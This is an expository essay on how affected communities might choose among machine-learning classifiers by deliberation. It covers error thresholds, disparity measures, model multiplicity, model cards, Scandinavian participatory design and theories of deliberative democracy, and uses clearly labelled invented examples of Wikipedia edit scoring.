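# Choosing among machine-learning models by community deliberation

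## Why there is more than one model to choose from

In community deliberation, community stakeholders (the people who use a machine-learning model, are evaluated by it, or live with its results) compare several versions of it, called candidate models. They weigh the reasons for and against each one in a structured discussion, then choose one together. The practice belongs to participatory design, a tradition in which the people a system affects share in decisions about its design. More often, developers choose alone, usually by accuracy, the share of cases a model gets right. Accuracy is often not enough to choose a model, because for many tasks developers can build a large number of models that are about equally accurate but make different mistakes about different people.

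### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

Most of the models at issue are classifiers, programs that sort cases into two classes, such as damaging and harmless edits to an encyclopedia, or prisoners who will and won't reoffend. A developer trains a classifier on past cases for which the right answer is known. The classifier combines the features of a new case (for an edit, perhaps the number of slang words in it and whether the editor has an account) into a score, usually between 0 and 1. To turn scores into decisions, somebody has to pick a threshold, and the software assigns every case that scores above it to one class and the rest to the other.

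The score is not a probability. Wikimedia's *more better model information and threshold optimizations*, a technical post about the scoring of Wikipedia edits, gives the example of an edit that scores 0.955, which does not mean the edit has a 95.5% chance of being damaging. For that classifier, about 95% of flagged edits were damaging when the threshold was 0.93. The only way to learn what a threshold does is to test it on cases with known answers. A threshold also imposes a sharp cutoff on a continuous score. *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness*, a study of Wikipedia, makes use of the fact that an edit just above the cutoff gets a coloured flag and more attention from moderators, while a nearly identical edit just below it gets neither.

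A classifier makes a false positive when it flags a case it should not have, such as a good edit marked as damaging, and a false negative when it misses a case it should have flagged. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives, and lowering it does the reverse.

In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 edits to an online encyclopedia are damaging and 900 are good. One classifier scores all the edits, and the community considers three thresholds.

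| Threshold | Damaging edits caught | Damaging edits missed | Good edits wrongly flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90 | 10 | 160 | 83% |
| Middle | 70 | 30 | 40 | 93% |
| High | 30 | 70 | 5 | 92.5% |

Accuracy rules out the low threshold but barely separates the other two, which differ by half a percentage point, or five edits in a thousand. But the choice between them makes a large difference to patrollers, the volunteers who check new edits. They have 110 flagged edits to read at the middle threshold and 35 at the high one, while the number of damaging edits that get past them rises from 30 to 70. The middle threshold also wrongly flags 40 good edits, compared with 5 at the high one, and each wrong flag on a newcomer's edit may discourage that person from volunteering.

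If 10% of edits are damaging, a model that flags nothing is 90% accurate, so accuracy can be misleading. Test counts in Halfaker and Geiger's *ORES* (2020) give an accuracy of about 94.6% for one of the English-language models in ORES, a service that scored Wikipedia edits for likely damage. Flagging nothing would have been 96.2% accurate on the same edits but would have caught none of the 743 damaging ones, whereas the model caught 412.

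Accuracy behaves like this because it counts every error the same. Suppose instead that one missed damaging edit is as bad as *w* wrongly flagged good ones. The cost of each threshold in the invented example is then its false positives plus *w* times its false negatives:

- low: 160 + 10*w*
- middle: 40 + 30*w*
- high: 5 + 70*w*

The middle threshold does the least total harm only when *w* is between 0.875 and 6. Someone who thinks a missed edit is more than six times as bad as a false accusation should prefer the low threshold, despite its lower accuracy, and someone who thinks a false accusation is even 15% worse than a missed edit should prefer the high one. Test data can't determine the right value of *w*, because that value depends on how much the community minds each kind of harm.

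People in different positions often disagree about which errors matter most. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2019) points out that people who run a surveillance system may want few missed targets, while the people under surveillance may want few false alarms. The right balance also depends on the task. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues, 2026) notes that a skin cancer detector should perhaps miss as few cancers as possible, whereas a filter for job applications needs special care to avoid disadvantaging protected groups. The paper interprets the accuracy requirement in the European Union's AI Act broadly enough to include such task-specific concerns. The European Commission's request for technical standards defines accuracy as the capability to perform the intended task, and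 warns against confusing it with the share of correct predictions.

### When the errors fall on different people

Suppose that 300 of the 900 good edits come from newcomers and 600 from experienced editors, and that at the middle threshold 30 of the 40 wrong flags are on newcomers' edits. The classifier then wrongly flags 10% of newcomers' good edits and under 2% of experienced editors'. Such a difference in error rates between groups is called a disparity. Now suppose a developer trains another classifier on different features. It also catches 70 damaging edits and wrongly flags 40 good ones, so its accuracy is still 93%, but only 14 of the wrong flags are on newcomers' edits. It wrongly flags 4.7% of newcomers' good edits and 4.3% of experienced editors'.

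There is more than one way to put a number on disparity. Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2020), in *Keeping Designers in the Loop*, take the gap between two groups in the count of false positives and the gap in the count of false negatives, and use whichever is larger:

max( |FP(a₁) − FP(a₀)|, |FN(a₁) − FN(a₀)| )

They chose counts over rates because counts are easier to explain to non-experts. That is reasonable for their data, which held 1,500 Black and 1,500 white defendants, but counts can mislead when the groups differ in size. The invented second classifier has a disparity of 12 wrong flags by count, although it treats the two groups almost identically. A community that wants to reduce disparity has to decide whether to measure it by counts or by rates.

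Reducing disparity can also make a model less accurate. Yu and colleagues built a family of models to predict whether a defendant would reoffend, using records published by the newsroom ProPublica. Reducing the disparity between Black and white defendants from 158 to 21 raised the total number of errors from 1,253 to 1,651. The models along this trade-off curve are Pareto-optimal, meaning that no available alternative improves on any of them in one criterion without being worse in another.

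Pareto-optimality helps rule out bad options. If someone proposed a fourth threshold-and-model combination for the encyclopedia that caught 65 damaging edits and wrongly flagged 50 good ones, it would be worse than the middle threshold on both counts, and nobody would need to discuss it. The same test cannot rule out the low, middle or high threshold, because moving from any one to another reduces one kind of error and increases the other, so people with different priorities will disagree about which to use.

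### Many models, one accuracy

The two invented classifiers with 93% accuracy, whose errors harm different people, are a case of model multiplicity. *Model Multiplicity* (Black, Raghavan and Barocas, 2022) uses the term for models that are equally accurate at a task but differ in their internal workings or predictions. Two lending models might approve the same applicants, one because of income and tax payments and the other because of gender. Or they might approve different applicants, and an applicant whom only one model rejects can fairly ask why the lender did not use the other.

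Multiplicity arises from the many small decisions that go into building a model. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025) reviews 80 papers and sorts these decisions by motive. Some are intentional, such as adding a constraint to make a model fairer. Some are conventional, such as using a neural network because it is common practice. Others are arbitrary, such as the random number that starts the training. Under the paper's general definition, two models are equally good if they differ by no more than a fixed tolerance on every performance measure the developer has set. They show multiplicity if they also differ by more than a tolerance on something else that matters, such as fairness, complexity or the explanations they yield.

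Equally accurate models can make errors on entirely different cases. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2020) gives an example with 100 data points in four groups of 25. The four best linear classifiers each get a different group wrong and the other three right, so all are 75% accurate. If the points were people, the choice of classifier would determine which quarter of them were misjudged.

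When the answer is yes or no, two models can disagree about a case only if one of them is wrong, so the share of cases on which they disagree cannot exceed the sum of their error rates. For two models with 93% accuracy, the limit is 14% of cases. On the ProPublica data, Marx and colleagues found that a model only 1% less accurate than the best one gave predictions that conflicted with the best model's for over 17% of people. For 44% of people, at least one competing model within that margin would have reversed the prediction. Marx and colleagues conclude that these people "should have a say in model selection".

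Multiplicity is less severe in some other data. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) examines RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to assess the risk that an inmate will reoffend. Singh and Castillo trained 78 new models with similar accuracy and similar disparities. Two models drawn at random agreed about 91% of the time, and all 78 agreed for nearly 70% of people. The disagreements mostly concerned people close to the threshold. Singh and Castillo suggest that their extra requirements may have narrowed the range of possible models, since every model had to keep disparities low and lower a person's score for progress in rehabilitation. The severity of multiplicity should therefore be measured for each task rather than assumed.

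Yet the same study contains a real counterpart to the middle and high thresholds. On 1,881 people released in 2019, the deployed RisCanvi model was 71.5% accurate. It missed 84.3% of those who went on to reoffend and wrongly flagged 5.2% of those who did not. Singh and Castillo's preferred alternative, which gives each person the lowest score that any model in the pool assigns, was 71.2% accurate, missed 31.1% and wrongly flagged 27.8%. The deployed model missed about 460 reoffenders and wrongly flagged about 70 people, while the alternative missed about 170 and wrongly flagged about 370. A manager looking only at accuracy would see a difference of 0.3 points. The comparison also suggests that a community's choice has most effect when it is between different balances of error, which changes the outcome for hundreds of people, whereas switching among the 78 similar models changes it for a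 minority near the threshold.

It is unclear whether better technology will shrink the problem. Only one set of predictions can be perfect, so models that come close enough to perfection must make nearly the same predictions. Black and colleagues argue that real models are far from that point, and that complex ones are more sensitive to arbitrary choices in training, so gains in accuracy can bring more multiplicity. By contrast, *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) reports that, for predictions about patients, models with more capacity were more accurate and their predictions conflicted less. Both can be true of different tasks. When an outcome is as noisy as whether a person will reoffend, models still make many errors, and different models can make them about different people.

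A developer who selects a model on accuracy alone leaves its levels of disparity and explainability to chance. In *Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Black, Koepke and colleagues argue that organisations that use algorithms in housing, employment or credit should have a duty to search for less discriminatory versions and use them. This duty would rule out some models, but it would not determine how many false positives a community should accept to avoid one false negative, or how much weight to give a clear explanation.

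In *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, Dotan and Milli (2020) argue that judging models by predictive accuracy, in settings with abundant data and computing power, favours the organisations that have those resources and counts against privacy and the environment. Their subject is how whole families of models, above all deep learning, come to dominate the field, so the argument bears less directly on a choice between two models trained on the same data. It does undercut the idea that choosing by accuracy involves no value judgement.

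### Three decisions with one name

"Choosing a model" can refer to setting a threshold, picking among trained models, or deciding whether to use a model at all.

Setting a threshold doesn't require retraining the model, so different users can run the same model at different thresholds. Halfaker and Geiger describe a bot that undoes edits automatically, for which at least 90% of flagged edits should be damaging. Patrollers read the flagged edits themselves, so they can accept more false alarms. A suitable threshold for them catches at least 75% of damaging edits while leaving as few edits as possible to read.

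Choosing among trained models can change which features count, whether an outsider can understand how a model reaches its predictions, and how errors divide between groups at the same overall accuracy. But whoever builds the models decides which options the community has, so it cannot pick a model with low disparity unless a developer has trained one.

A community choosing among models may also have the option of using none. Marx and colleagues suggest that in criminal justice, when equally good models give conflicting predictions about a person, a court might ignore the prediction or forgo the system entirely. Halfaker and Geiger report that volunteers at Wikipedia play a critical part in deciding that a model is necessary. A community that has only voted on thresholds has exercised much less power than one that could have refused to use a model, even if both have "chosen a model".

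### The model card

People cannot compare candidate models without a readable description of each. The usual format is the model card, which Mitchell and colleagues proposed as a one- or two-page document to accompany a trained model. It covers who built the model and when, what it should and should not be used for, the training and test data, and any ethical concerns and caveats. Its main part is test results broken down by group and by combinations of groups, such as older men or younger women. Ideally, a digital card should have a slider that shows how the errors change with the decision threshold. Mitchell and colleagues intended the cards partly for comparing candidate models before deployment, on fairness as well as traditional measures.

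Their sample card describes a classifier that detects smiles in photographs. The card shows that when the classifier labels a face "smiling," it is wrong much more often for older men than for other groups. It also misses a larger share of real smiles among men than among women. A single accuracy figure would hide both differences. The card does not establish whether they matter, and they may be tolerable in an app that picks out fun moments from a photo album.

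Model cards have limits that matter more when laypeople rely on them. Mitchell and colleagues concede that a card is only as good as the integrity of whoever writes it, and they doubt that any standard format could soon prevent misleading cards. They also intended a card to accompany a model only after a careful review had found that the foreseeable benefits outweigh the foreseeable risks. A community that first learns about a project from its model cards may therefore become involved after someone else has decided to use a model at all.

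When a community has accurate model cards for several good candidates, discussing them may or may not change which model it chooses. Finding out requires comparing its choice with what the same people, or similar people, would have picked without discussion. Even if the discussion does change the choice, patrollers and newcomers will face the same errors as before unless the organisation in charge deploys the chosen model or threshold.

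## Arguments for and against letting affected people choose by deliberation

The idea that people should help choose the computer systems that affect them took shape in Scandinavian workplaces in the 1970s, when employers were introducing computers to plan and control work and trade unions wanted a say. The unions soon found that employers could invite workers to meetings and still build the systems they had planned.

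### Unions and computers in Scandinavia

In 1970 the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union decided to start its own research on computer-based planning. Nygaard and Bergo (1975), in *The Trade Unions*, describe this as the first major research project in Norway that a union ran without employers. The original plan was conventional, with researchers studying the systems and local unions at four workplaces commenting. Ehn recounts in *Scandinavian Design* that union members could not apply the findings to their daily work, so local unions picked the problems instead and researchers helped them. Groups of workers met at least twice a week, began with difficulties that everyone on the shop floor knew, and learned about data processing as they needed it.

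The best-known results were the "data agreements". A national agreement of April 1975 required Norwegian employers to inform shop stewards, the workers' elected representatives, about planned systems before management carried out its decisions. Employers had to use language that non-specialists could understand and give the stewards access to the documentation. According to teaching slides from the University of Oslo (2022), the participation rules in Norway's present Working Environment Act come from these agreements. Sweden formally went further in 1977, with a law that required employers to negotiate before any major change in production, but the employer alone decided if the two sides failed to agree.

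A locomotive repair shop in Örebro, Sweden, shows why that last point matters. In 1974 the state railway announced a planning system called ISA-KLAR, which would split each repair into tiny steps, down to removing a single cotter pin, and prescribe their order, timing and tools. Management gave the union at least one seat in every project group. After two years the union was still unhappy with its influence and turned to DEMOS, a research project on unions and computers. Ehn, who worked on DEMOS, calls the union's chances of shaping the system from inside the project groups "more or less illusory". The groups discussed technical details, but how the shop should plan its work was never on the agenda.

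The union ran its own study with a group of 14 people. The group concluded that ISA-KLAR had to stop until the two sides agreed on its design and use, and the central union backed this demand. Management accepted and appointed new planning groups, in which the repair workers did the design work in practice. They proposed that teams plan their own work and that everyone learn every task, from dismantling to final assembly. In 1978 the union asked for the right to negotiate the terms of any future project before it began, and for the employer to budget for a parallel union investigation. Ehn cites a later evaluation that credits the union's perspective, the collective agreement and a real dialogue with management. But the shop also had a new managing director whose ideas about efficiency largely matched the union's, so it is hard to know how much the workers' study achieved by itself.

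Bargaining over a system was of limited use if vendors sold only systems that workers disliked, so from 1981 to 1984 the UTOPIA project tried to design a better one. Researchers and the Nordic Graphic Workers' Union worked on page layout and image processing for newspapers. *Designing Democracy*, a history of UTOPIA, contrasts the project's aims, such as job skills and the quality of work, with the efficiency that companies usually pursued. Diagrams of information flows meant little to the graphic workers, so the designers made mock-ups, using boxes as the mouse and laser printer. The workers then showed what they needed by laying out pages.

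Yet the system never went into regular use. *User Participation and Democracy* (Bjerknes and Bratteteig, 1995) reports that some newspapers tested it, but the vendor ran short of capital before finishing a commercial product. Bjerknes and Bratteteig also criticise the project for serving one occupation at the expense of others. The women who typed up journalists' copy stood to gain from taking over some of the graphic workers' tasks, but the work agreements barely reflected their view. Bjerknes and Bratteteig also worked on Florence, a smaller project that built a system with hospital nurses between 1984 and 1987. The ward kept using that system after the project ended.

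Bjerknes and Bratteteig list three usual reasons for involving users. Users know things that improve the system. Taking part gives them realistic expectations and lowers their resistance to change. And members of an organisation have a right to take part in decisions likely to affect their work. A manager who cares only about productivity could accept the first two reasons. The third would hold even if experts could build an equally good system alone. Ehn bases it on a democratic ideal that gives everyone "the right to participate equally in decisions concerning his or her life".

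If people have a right to a say because a decision affects their lives, that right extends beyond factory workers to a defendant whom a model scores or a newcomer whose edits it flags. But the Örebro workers had a union and could call on a national organisation, a collective agreement and friendly researchers, while most community stakeholders have no comparable support.

### Value-sensitive design

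In the 1990s and 2000s, researchers in the United States developed an approach that covers more people but focuses less on who decides. *Value Sensitive Design* (Friedman, Kahn and Borning, 2003) defines a value as whatever a person or group considers important in life. It distinguishes direct stakeholders, who use a system or its output, from indirect stakeholders, who are affected by the system without using it. One example in the paper is medical records software, which designers had often built for insurers, hospitals, doctors and nurses, with too little regard for patients' privacy.

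A value-sensitive designer moves back and forth between three kinds of investigation, and can do all of them conscientiously while still making every decision alone. Conceptual work identifies the stakeholders, the values at issue and possible conflicts between them. Empirical work uses interviews, observation or experiments to learn what people want and how they behave. Technical work examines how particular features help or hinder a value. For instance, an online calendar that shows everyone's appointments in detail makes staff more accountable but gives them less privacy.

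Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2018), in *Value-Sensitive Algorithm Design*, adapted the approach to algorithms and tried it on English Wikipedia. WikiProjects, groups of volunteers who look after articles on a topic, were losing members, and the researchers wanted to recommend editors whom the projects might recruit. Their method has five steps:

1. Learn what the stakeholders want. The researchers used earlier studies to understand newcomers and Wikipedia as a whole, and surveyed the projects, where 59 members of 17 WikiProjects replied. Organisers tended to prefer experienced recruits, although Wikipedia also badly needed to keep its beginners. Organisers also wanted to send the invitations themselves.
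2. Turn those wishes into prototypes. The researchers dropped any design that a group strongly opposed, such as automatic invitations. Where people disagreed, they built several versions. Two algorithms matched an editor's interests to a project's topic, and two looked for links or similarities with its current members. All of them ranked beginners separately, so that experienced editors would not crowd them out.
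3. Settle how to work with the community. The researchers published their plan in advance and let organisers sign up if they wished.
4. Deploy, listen and revise. The researchers sent out four batches of recommendations over six months. When organisers noticed that some recommended editors had a history of vandalism, the researchers added a filter. They withdrew two algorithms whose rationale confused organisers, and later restored one with a new explanation.
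5. Evaluate the algorithms on acceptance and on their effects on the community as well as on accuracy.

Sixteen organisers used the tool and sent 100 invitations from 385 recommendations. The simplest algorithm counted recent edits to the project's articles, and organisers invited 47% of the editors it suggested. They invited between 16% and 28% of those suggested by the other three. Among experienced newcomers who were invited, edits to the project's articles fell by 19% over the two weeks of observation, compared with 62% among similar editors who were not invited. Inviting beginners had no measurable effect. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the organisers, who chose whom to invite, may have picked people who would have stayed anyway.

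Stakeholders in this project influenced the options before anyone had built them, so they had more say than a community does when a developer presents finished candidate models. But the researchers translated people's wishes into designs, and stakeholders never chose among the four algorithms as a group. They didn't have to, since each organiser could ignore recommendations they disliked. A bot that automatically undoes edits is harder to share because it needs one threshold for everybody. Zhu and colleagues list how to handle value conflicts as one of their method's unsolved problems, and suggest looking for ways people could design algorithms collectively and negotiate the results in public.

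### The case for discussion

A group can settle a conflict by voting or by another form of preference aggregation, which combines individual choices without requiring anyone to talk. In *Deliberation as Discussion*, Fearon (1998) gives six good reasons a group might have for discussing the matter first. Discussion can reveal what only some members know. It can help people think through a problem too complicated for any one of them, and it pushes them to justify their demands in terms that others could accept. It may make the decision legitimate in the group's eyes, and therefore easier to carry out. It may also improve the participants, and it may be the right way to treat people regardless of the outcome.

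The invented encyclopedia illustrates the argument from information. A member who thinks a missed damaging edit is 1.5 times as bad as a wrong flag votes for the middle threshold, because its weighted error total on the test figures is 85 (40 wrong flags plus 1.5 × 30 missed edits), compared with 110 for the high threshold.

Now a patroller mentions that volunteers have time to read only 60 flagged edits for every thousand edits made, and that an unread flag has no effect. If they read 60 of the middle threshold's 110 flagged edits at random, they catch about 38 damaging edits and act wrongly on about 22 good ones. The weighted error total rises to 22 + 1.5 × 62 = 115, so the high threshold is now the better choice, even though nobody's values have changed. A ballot would not have revealed what the patroller knew, because it records people's choices but not their reasons.

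The discussion could also produce an option that was not on the ballot. Somebody might suggest a threshold between the two that flags 60 edits. If it caught 43 damaging edits and wrongly flagged 17 good ones, its cost would be 102.5, lower than that of either original threshold. In *The Model Card Authoring Toolkit*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022) give such new options as one reason to choose machine-learning models by deliberation. They also expect people who must defend their proposals to make more public-spirited ones. A patroller can vote for the high threshold because it means less reading, but will need a better reason to persuade an editor who wants damage removed.

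The philosopher Jürgen Habermas holds that a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could agree to it in a discussion where only the better argument counts. The philosopher Joshua Cohen applies a similar test to political decisions, which he considers legitimate when they could be the object of free and reasoned agreement among equals. *What Deliberative Democracy Means*, by Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson, holds that people who impose a decision on others owe them reasons they can understand. An administrator who sets a threshold and announces only the number does not meet this requirement, even if the threshold is a good one.

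Deliberation does not require unanimity. *Deliberation and Voting Rules* quotes Cohen's concession that even under ideal conditions people may find no reasons that convince everyone, and that deliberation then ends in a vote under some form of majority rule. Deliberation therefore also needs a voting rule, and the choice of rule can affect which model wins.

### What evidence could support each argument

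The case for deliberation combines three claims: it leads to better choices, people have a right to it, and it makes a choice legitimate. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) similarly separates instrumental reasons for participation, which depend on its results, from normative ones, which don't. Evidence can matter a great deal to one claim and be irrelevant to another.

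Experiments can test the claim that deliberation leads to better choices, but a before-and-after comparison proves little. People may change their minds because they read the model cards, had time to think, or talked. *Reasons and Inclusion* dealt with part of this problem by comparing people asked to deliberate against people who just talked or thought by themselves. Those who deliberated were more likely to change their position, and the more reasons and inclusion a group showed, the more likely its members were to change theirs. This supports the view that deliberation does something that private reflection does not, but it doesn't show that the new positions were better.

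Showing improvement is harder, because there is no correct threshold to compare the group's choice with. Researchers could check whether a group avoids models that are worse than another on every criterion, whether its members can predict what their choice will do, and whether they still endorse it after living with the errors for some months. They would also need a comparison group that receives the same facts in writing. If an announcement that patrollers can read only 60 edits changes as many votes as a meeting does, the meeting was not needed to convey that fact. Its advantage would be in bringing out facts that the organisers did not know they should announce.

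Results of this kind can't refute the argument from rights. If the repair workers had a right to a say in their own work, they would still have it even if engineers would have designed the same workshop. The relevant evidence is about power: who could attend, whether they could spare the time, whether they could reject every option, and whether the organisation had to follow the outcome. By those measures, the union's seats in the Örebro project groups gave it little power, even if everyone in the meetings was polite and well informed.

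Legitimacy has two meanings that call for different evidence. The first is that people accept the decision. To test this, an experimenter could give several groups the same model, tell some that their peers chose it after discussion and others that a manager chose it, and see whether those who wanted another model comply. The second, Cohen's, requires that a decision be justifiable to the people under it. A survey can't establish that, since people may accept a bad process because it was friendly. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, warn of "participation-washing" and note that designers have used participation where they expected public resistance to a product. High acceptance is ambiguous evidence unless participants also had a real chance to change the result.

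### Unequal voices and hidden conflict

Both Habermas and Cohen describe a discussion among equals, but real groups seldom consist of equals. Nancy Fraser, a political philosopher, argued in 1990 that people don't become equals by meeting as if they were. Setting status differences aside tends to help those who already speak in the accepted manner, and it makes their advantage harder to mention. The political scientist Lynn Sanders, in the 1997 article *Against Deliberation*, pointed to studies of American juries in which men and people of higher status talked more and had more influence. Sanders worried that some people's good arguments fail because of who makes them. In a discussion of thresholds, a patroller who has ten years' experience and knows the jargon will probably outtalk a newcomer whose only evidence is having been hurt by a wrong flag.

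This objection is serious, and it also weakens the information argument, because the newcomer knows something that patrollers don't. Replacing the discussion with a secret ballot would count each person once, but it would not remove the inequality. Robertson and Salehi (2020), in *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?*, studied San Francisco, where families ranked public schools and an algorithm assigned places. Parents had 72 elementary schools to consider. Many toured several in person and asked other parents for advice, and white, well-off parents said their peers favored the same few schools, which they saw as the best. Families' private rankings therefore already reflected who had time, a car and well-connected friends.

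Fraser and Sanders also suggested remedies. Fraser valued separate arenas where subordinate groups can work out their own position before facing everyone else, which is roughly what the union's investigation group gave the Örebro workers. Sanders wanted more room for testimony, in which people tell their own story without having to frame it as an argument for the common good. An organiser could let newcomers meet alone first, have them speak early, and finish with a secret ballot. To see whether this worked, researchers could record everyone's private choice before and after deliberation, and check whether groups drift towards what their high-status members initially wanted. They would need to interpret any drift carefully, because experienced members are sometimes right.

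The political theorist Chantal Mouffe makes the deeper objection that political conflict can't be reasoned away, and that any consensus reflects some group's temporary dominance and leaves somebody out. In her view, a healthy democracy lets opponents fight as adversaries who respect each other's right to disagree. Sloane and colleagues describe the same split within participatory design, where some designers look for consensus and others value friction. The Scandinavian researchers sided early with those who value friction. Ehn rejects the "harmony view" that conflicts at work come from misunderstandings that good analysis can clear up.

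The threshold example partly supports Mouffe. Suppose a patroller thinks a missed edit is eight times as bad as a wrong flag, and a newcomer thinks it is half as bad. Even if they agree on every figure in the table, the patroller will want the low threshold and the newcomer the high one. The middle threshold is second best for both. If the group adopts it and reports a consensus, outsiders will not learn that both sides compromised.

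However, the encyclopedia still needs a threshold despite the conflict. Participants can record the vote, publish the losing side's reasons and set a date to review the decision. Bjerknes and Bratteteig add that a pure conflict view was difficult to act on even in the 1970s. Projects inside a company needed some cooperation from management, and treating workers as one side hid conflicts among the workers themselves, as the typists found.

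### When people like none of the options

Robertson and Salehi object mainly to the set of options people are given to choose from. San Francisco introduced its school assignment system in 2011, hoping for fairer access and more diverse classrooms, but by 2018 the school board had voted to redesign it. The system used families' rankings of schools to measure what they wanted. Robertson and Salehi argue that this approach assumes that people have fixed preferences over the available options, that those preferences contain everything relevant about their needs, and that some combination of those preferences is best for the group.

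All three failed in San Francisco. Parents formed their preferences as they went along, influenced by their friends. A family without a car could not realistically choose a distant school, so its ranking partly reflected the lack of school buses. Even if every child had got their first choice, the schools would have remained heavily segregated. The city's African American Parent Advisory Council wanted good programmes in under-resourced neighbourhoods, so that children would not have to leave their communities for a decent school, but parents could not express this in a ranking.

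Robertson and Salehi recommend deliberation as one of several remedies, but a discussion restricted to three thresholds still has the problem they want to remedy. A community can argue carefully about which of three models should score defendants when most of its members would prefer that the court spend the money on something else. Delgado and colleagues report that critics call it "pseudo-participation" when people only select or evaluate options that others have defined.

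The strength of this argument depends on why the options are limited. Some limits come from the data, and a community that rejects every available balance of errors must either accept one or do without the classifier. This is a reason to explain the trade-off well. Other limits come from earlier decisions, such as which features to use, which groups to measure disparity for, and whether to build a model at all. The community can reasonably ask to reopen those decisions. In interviews for *Stakeholder Participation in AI* (Delgado, Yang and colleagues, 2021), people who ran public-sector projects described laws that already required risk-assessment tools, so stakeholders could discuss only how to deploy them.

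Choosing from a menu of models means more if "none of these" is an option with real consequences and participants can send developers away to build something else. Robertson and Salehi suggest that people could also help set a system's parameters and deliberate about which criteria it should consider. They concede that simply collecting preferences can work when stakeholders have roughly equal power and resources. That may be enough for experienced patrollers setting the threshold for their own reading list. The objection is much stronger when the people affected by the model have the least influence over what gets built.

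### Whether lay people know enough

A data scientist might object that deliberation is too hard for amateurs. Few people can read a table of error rates correctly, and a majority of confused people may choose worse than one competent engineer. Zhu and colleagues give this worry some support. They found it difficult to explain their algorithms well enough for stakeholders to offer sensible feedback, and they withdrew one algorithm because it confused organisers. That algorithm looked for social ties to current members, which earlier research on 15 years of Wikipedia data had linked to newcomers who thrive.

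More discussion won't necessarily help. *Information Sharing in Small Group Deliberation* reviews work in psychology and game theory suggesting that knowledge held by few members, including experts' technical knowledge, may never reach the rest of the group. Pincione and Tesón, in *Rational Choice and Democratic Deliberation*, are sceptical of public deliberation in general. They argue that citizens have little reason to study hard questions, since one vote among millions hardly matters, and that politicians benefit from repeating simple errors. This problem should be milder in a dozen-person panel choosing a model its members will use, because each vote has a fair chance of deciding the result.

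The usual reply is that experts should supply the figures and community stakeholders should decide how much each outcome matters. Engineers know how many good edits a threshold will flag, but they have no special knowledge of how bad it is to drive a newcomer away. When a specialist reviewed the Örebro repair workers' plans, even the technical details needed only minor adjustments, though the workers were redesigning work they already understood. UTOPIA's graphic workers could contribute only after the designers replaced their diagrams with mock-ups, which suggests that some apparent ignorance comes from bad explanations.

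The choice between measuring disparity by counts or by rates can determine which model appears fair, even though it looks like a technical detail. An expert who prepares the figures therefore influences the value judgments too, often without intending to. Participants need someone on their side who can question the figures, which is why the Örebro union asked for a parallel investigation at the employer's expense.

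A compromise would let everyone speak and leave the decision to an expert. Dessein (2007), in *Why a Group Needs a Leader*, offers a mathematical model of a committee in which this often works better than a majority vote, because members waste less of the discussion pursuing their own gain. For someone who cares only about the quality of the decision, that is a good argument for making deliberation advisory, but it holds only if the expert wants roughly what the group wants. The Örebro workers could give their views for two years but had no power to decide, and management kept developing ISA-KLAR during that time.

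## How separate preferences become one choice of model

When an organisation lets the community decide, members may still disagree after discussion. Majority voting works surprisingly well if they are only setting a threshold and care only about wrong flags and missed edits, but it becomes less reliable if they also care about disparity.

### One person's best threshold

Let *a* be the harm a person sees in flagging a good edit, compared with leaving it alone, and *b* the harm in missing a damaging edit, compared with catching it. Suppose also that the classifier's scores are calibrated, so that 30% of the edits scoring 0.3 are damaging, 60% of those scoring 0.6, and so on. An edit with score *s* is then good with probability 1 − *s*. Flagging it does an expected harm of *a*(1 − *s*), and leaving it does an expected harm of *bs*. Flagging is the better choice when

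*a*(1 − *s*) ≤ *bs*, which is the same as *s* ≥ *a*/(*a* + *b*).

The person's best threshold is therefore *a*/(*a* + *b*), which Elkan derived in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001). This is 0.5 for someone who thinks the two errors are equally bad, and 0.2 for someone who thinks a missed edit is four times as bad as the other error. A threshold of 0.2 means flagging many edits that are probably fine. Elkan notes that, for the same reason, a bank can be right to refuse a large credit card payment that is most likely legitimate.

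Only the ratio of *a* to *b* affects the result. A person with costs of 1 and 4 wants the same threshold as a person with costs of 100 and 400, so a preferred threshold doesn't show how strongly someone feels.

Suppose the person has to accept a threshold other than their best one. Raising the threshold slightly above *t* unflags the edits that score about *t*. For each of these edits, the expected harm from wrong flags falls by *a*(1 − *t*) and the expected harm from missed damage rises by *bt*, a net change of (*a* + *b*)*t* − *a*. This is negative when *t* is below the person's best threshold, *a*/(*a* + *b*), and positive above it, so expected harm falls as the threshold rises to that point and increases beyond it, staying level wherever no edits have scores. A person whose best threshold is 0.5 will prefer 0.6 to 0.7, and 0.4 to 0.3. Whether they prefer 0.4 or 0.6 depends on how the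 edits' scores are distributed between those two thresholds.

Raw scores are often not calibrated. According to *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025), modern neural networks tend to be overconfident and boosted trees, another common type of classifier, underconfident. As long as higher scores go with a higher rate of damage, the person who wanted a threshold of 0.5 can correct for this by using the raw score that corresponds to a 50% rate of damage in test cases. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out that a single decision-maker needs calibration only at their own threshold. For a group, scores must be calibrated at every threshold a member might want.

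Calibration also holds only on average. Edits that score 0.5 might be damaging 35% of the time when they come from newcomers and 65% of the time when they come from experienced editors. Perez-Lebel and colleagues show that such hidden differences can cause bad decisions that no threshold will correct. A community with this problem would need a different model, or at least different scores.

### Five editors and a majority vote

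Five editors have cost ratios *a*:*b* of 1:4, 2:3, 1:1, 3:1 and 9:1, so their best thresholds are 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. No alternative can beat the median, 0.5, in a majority vote, because the three editors who want 0.5 or more would vote against any lower threshold, and the three who want 0.5 or less would vote against any higher one.

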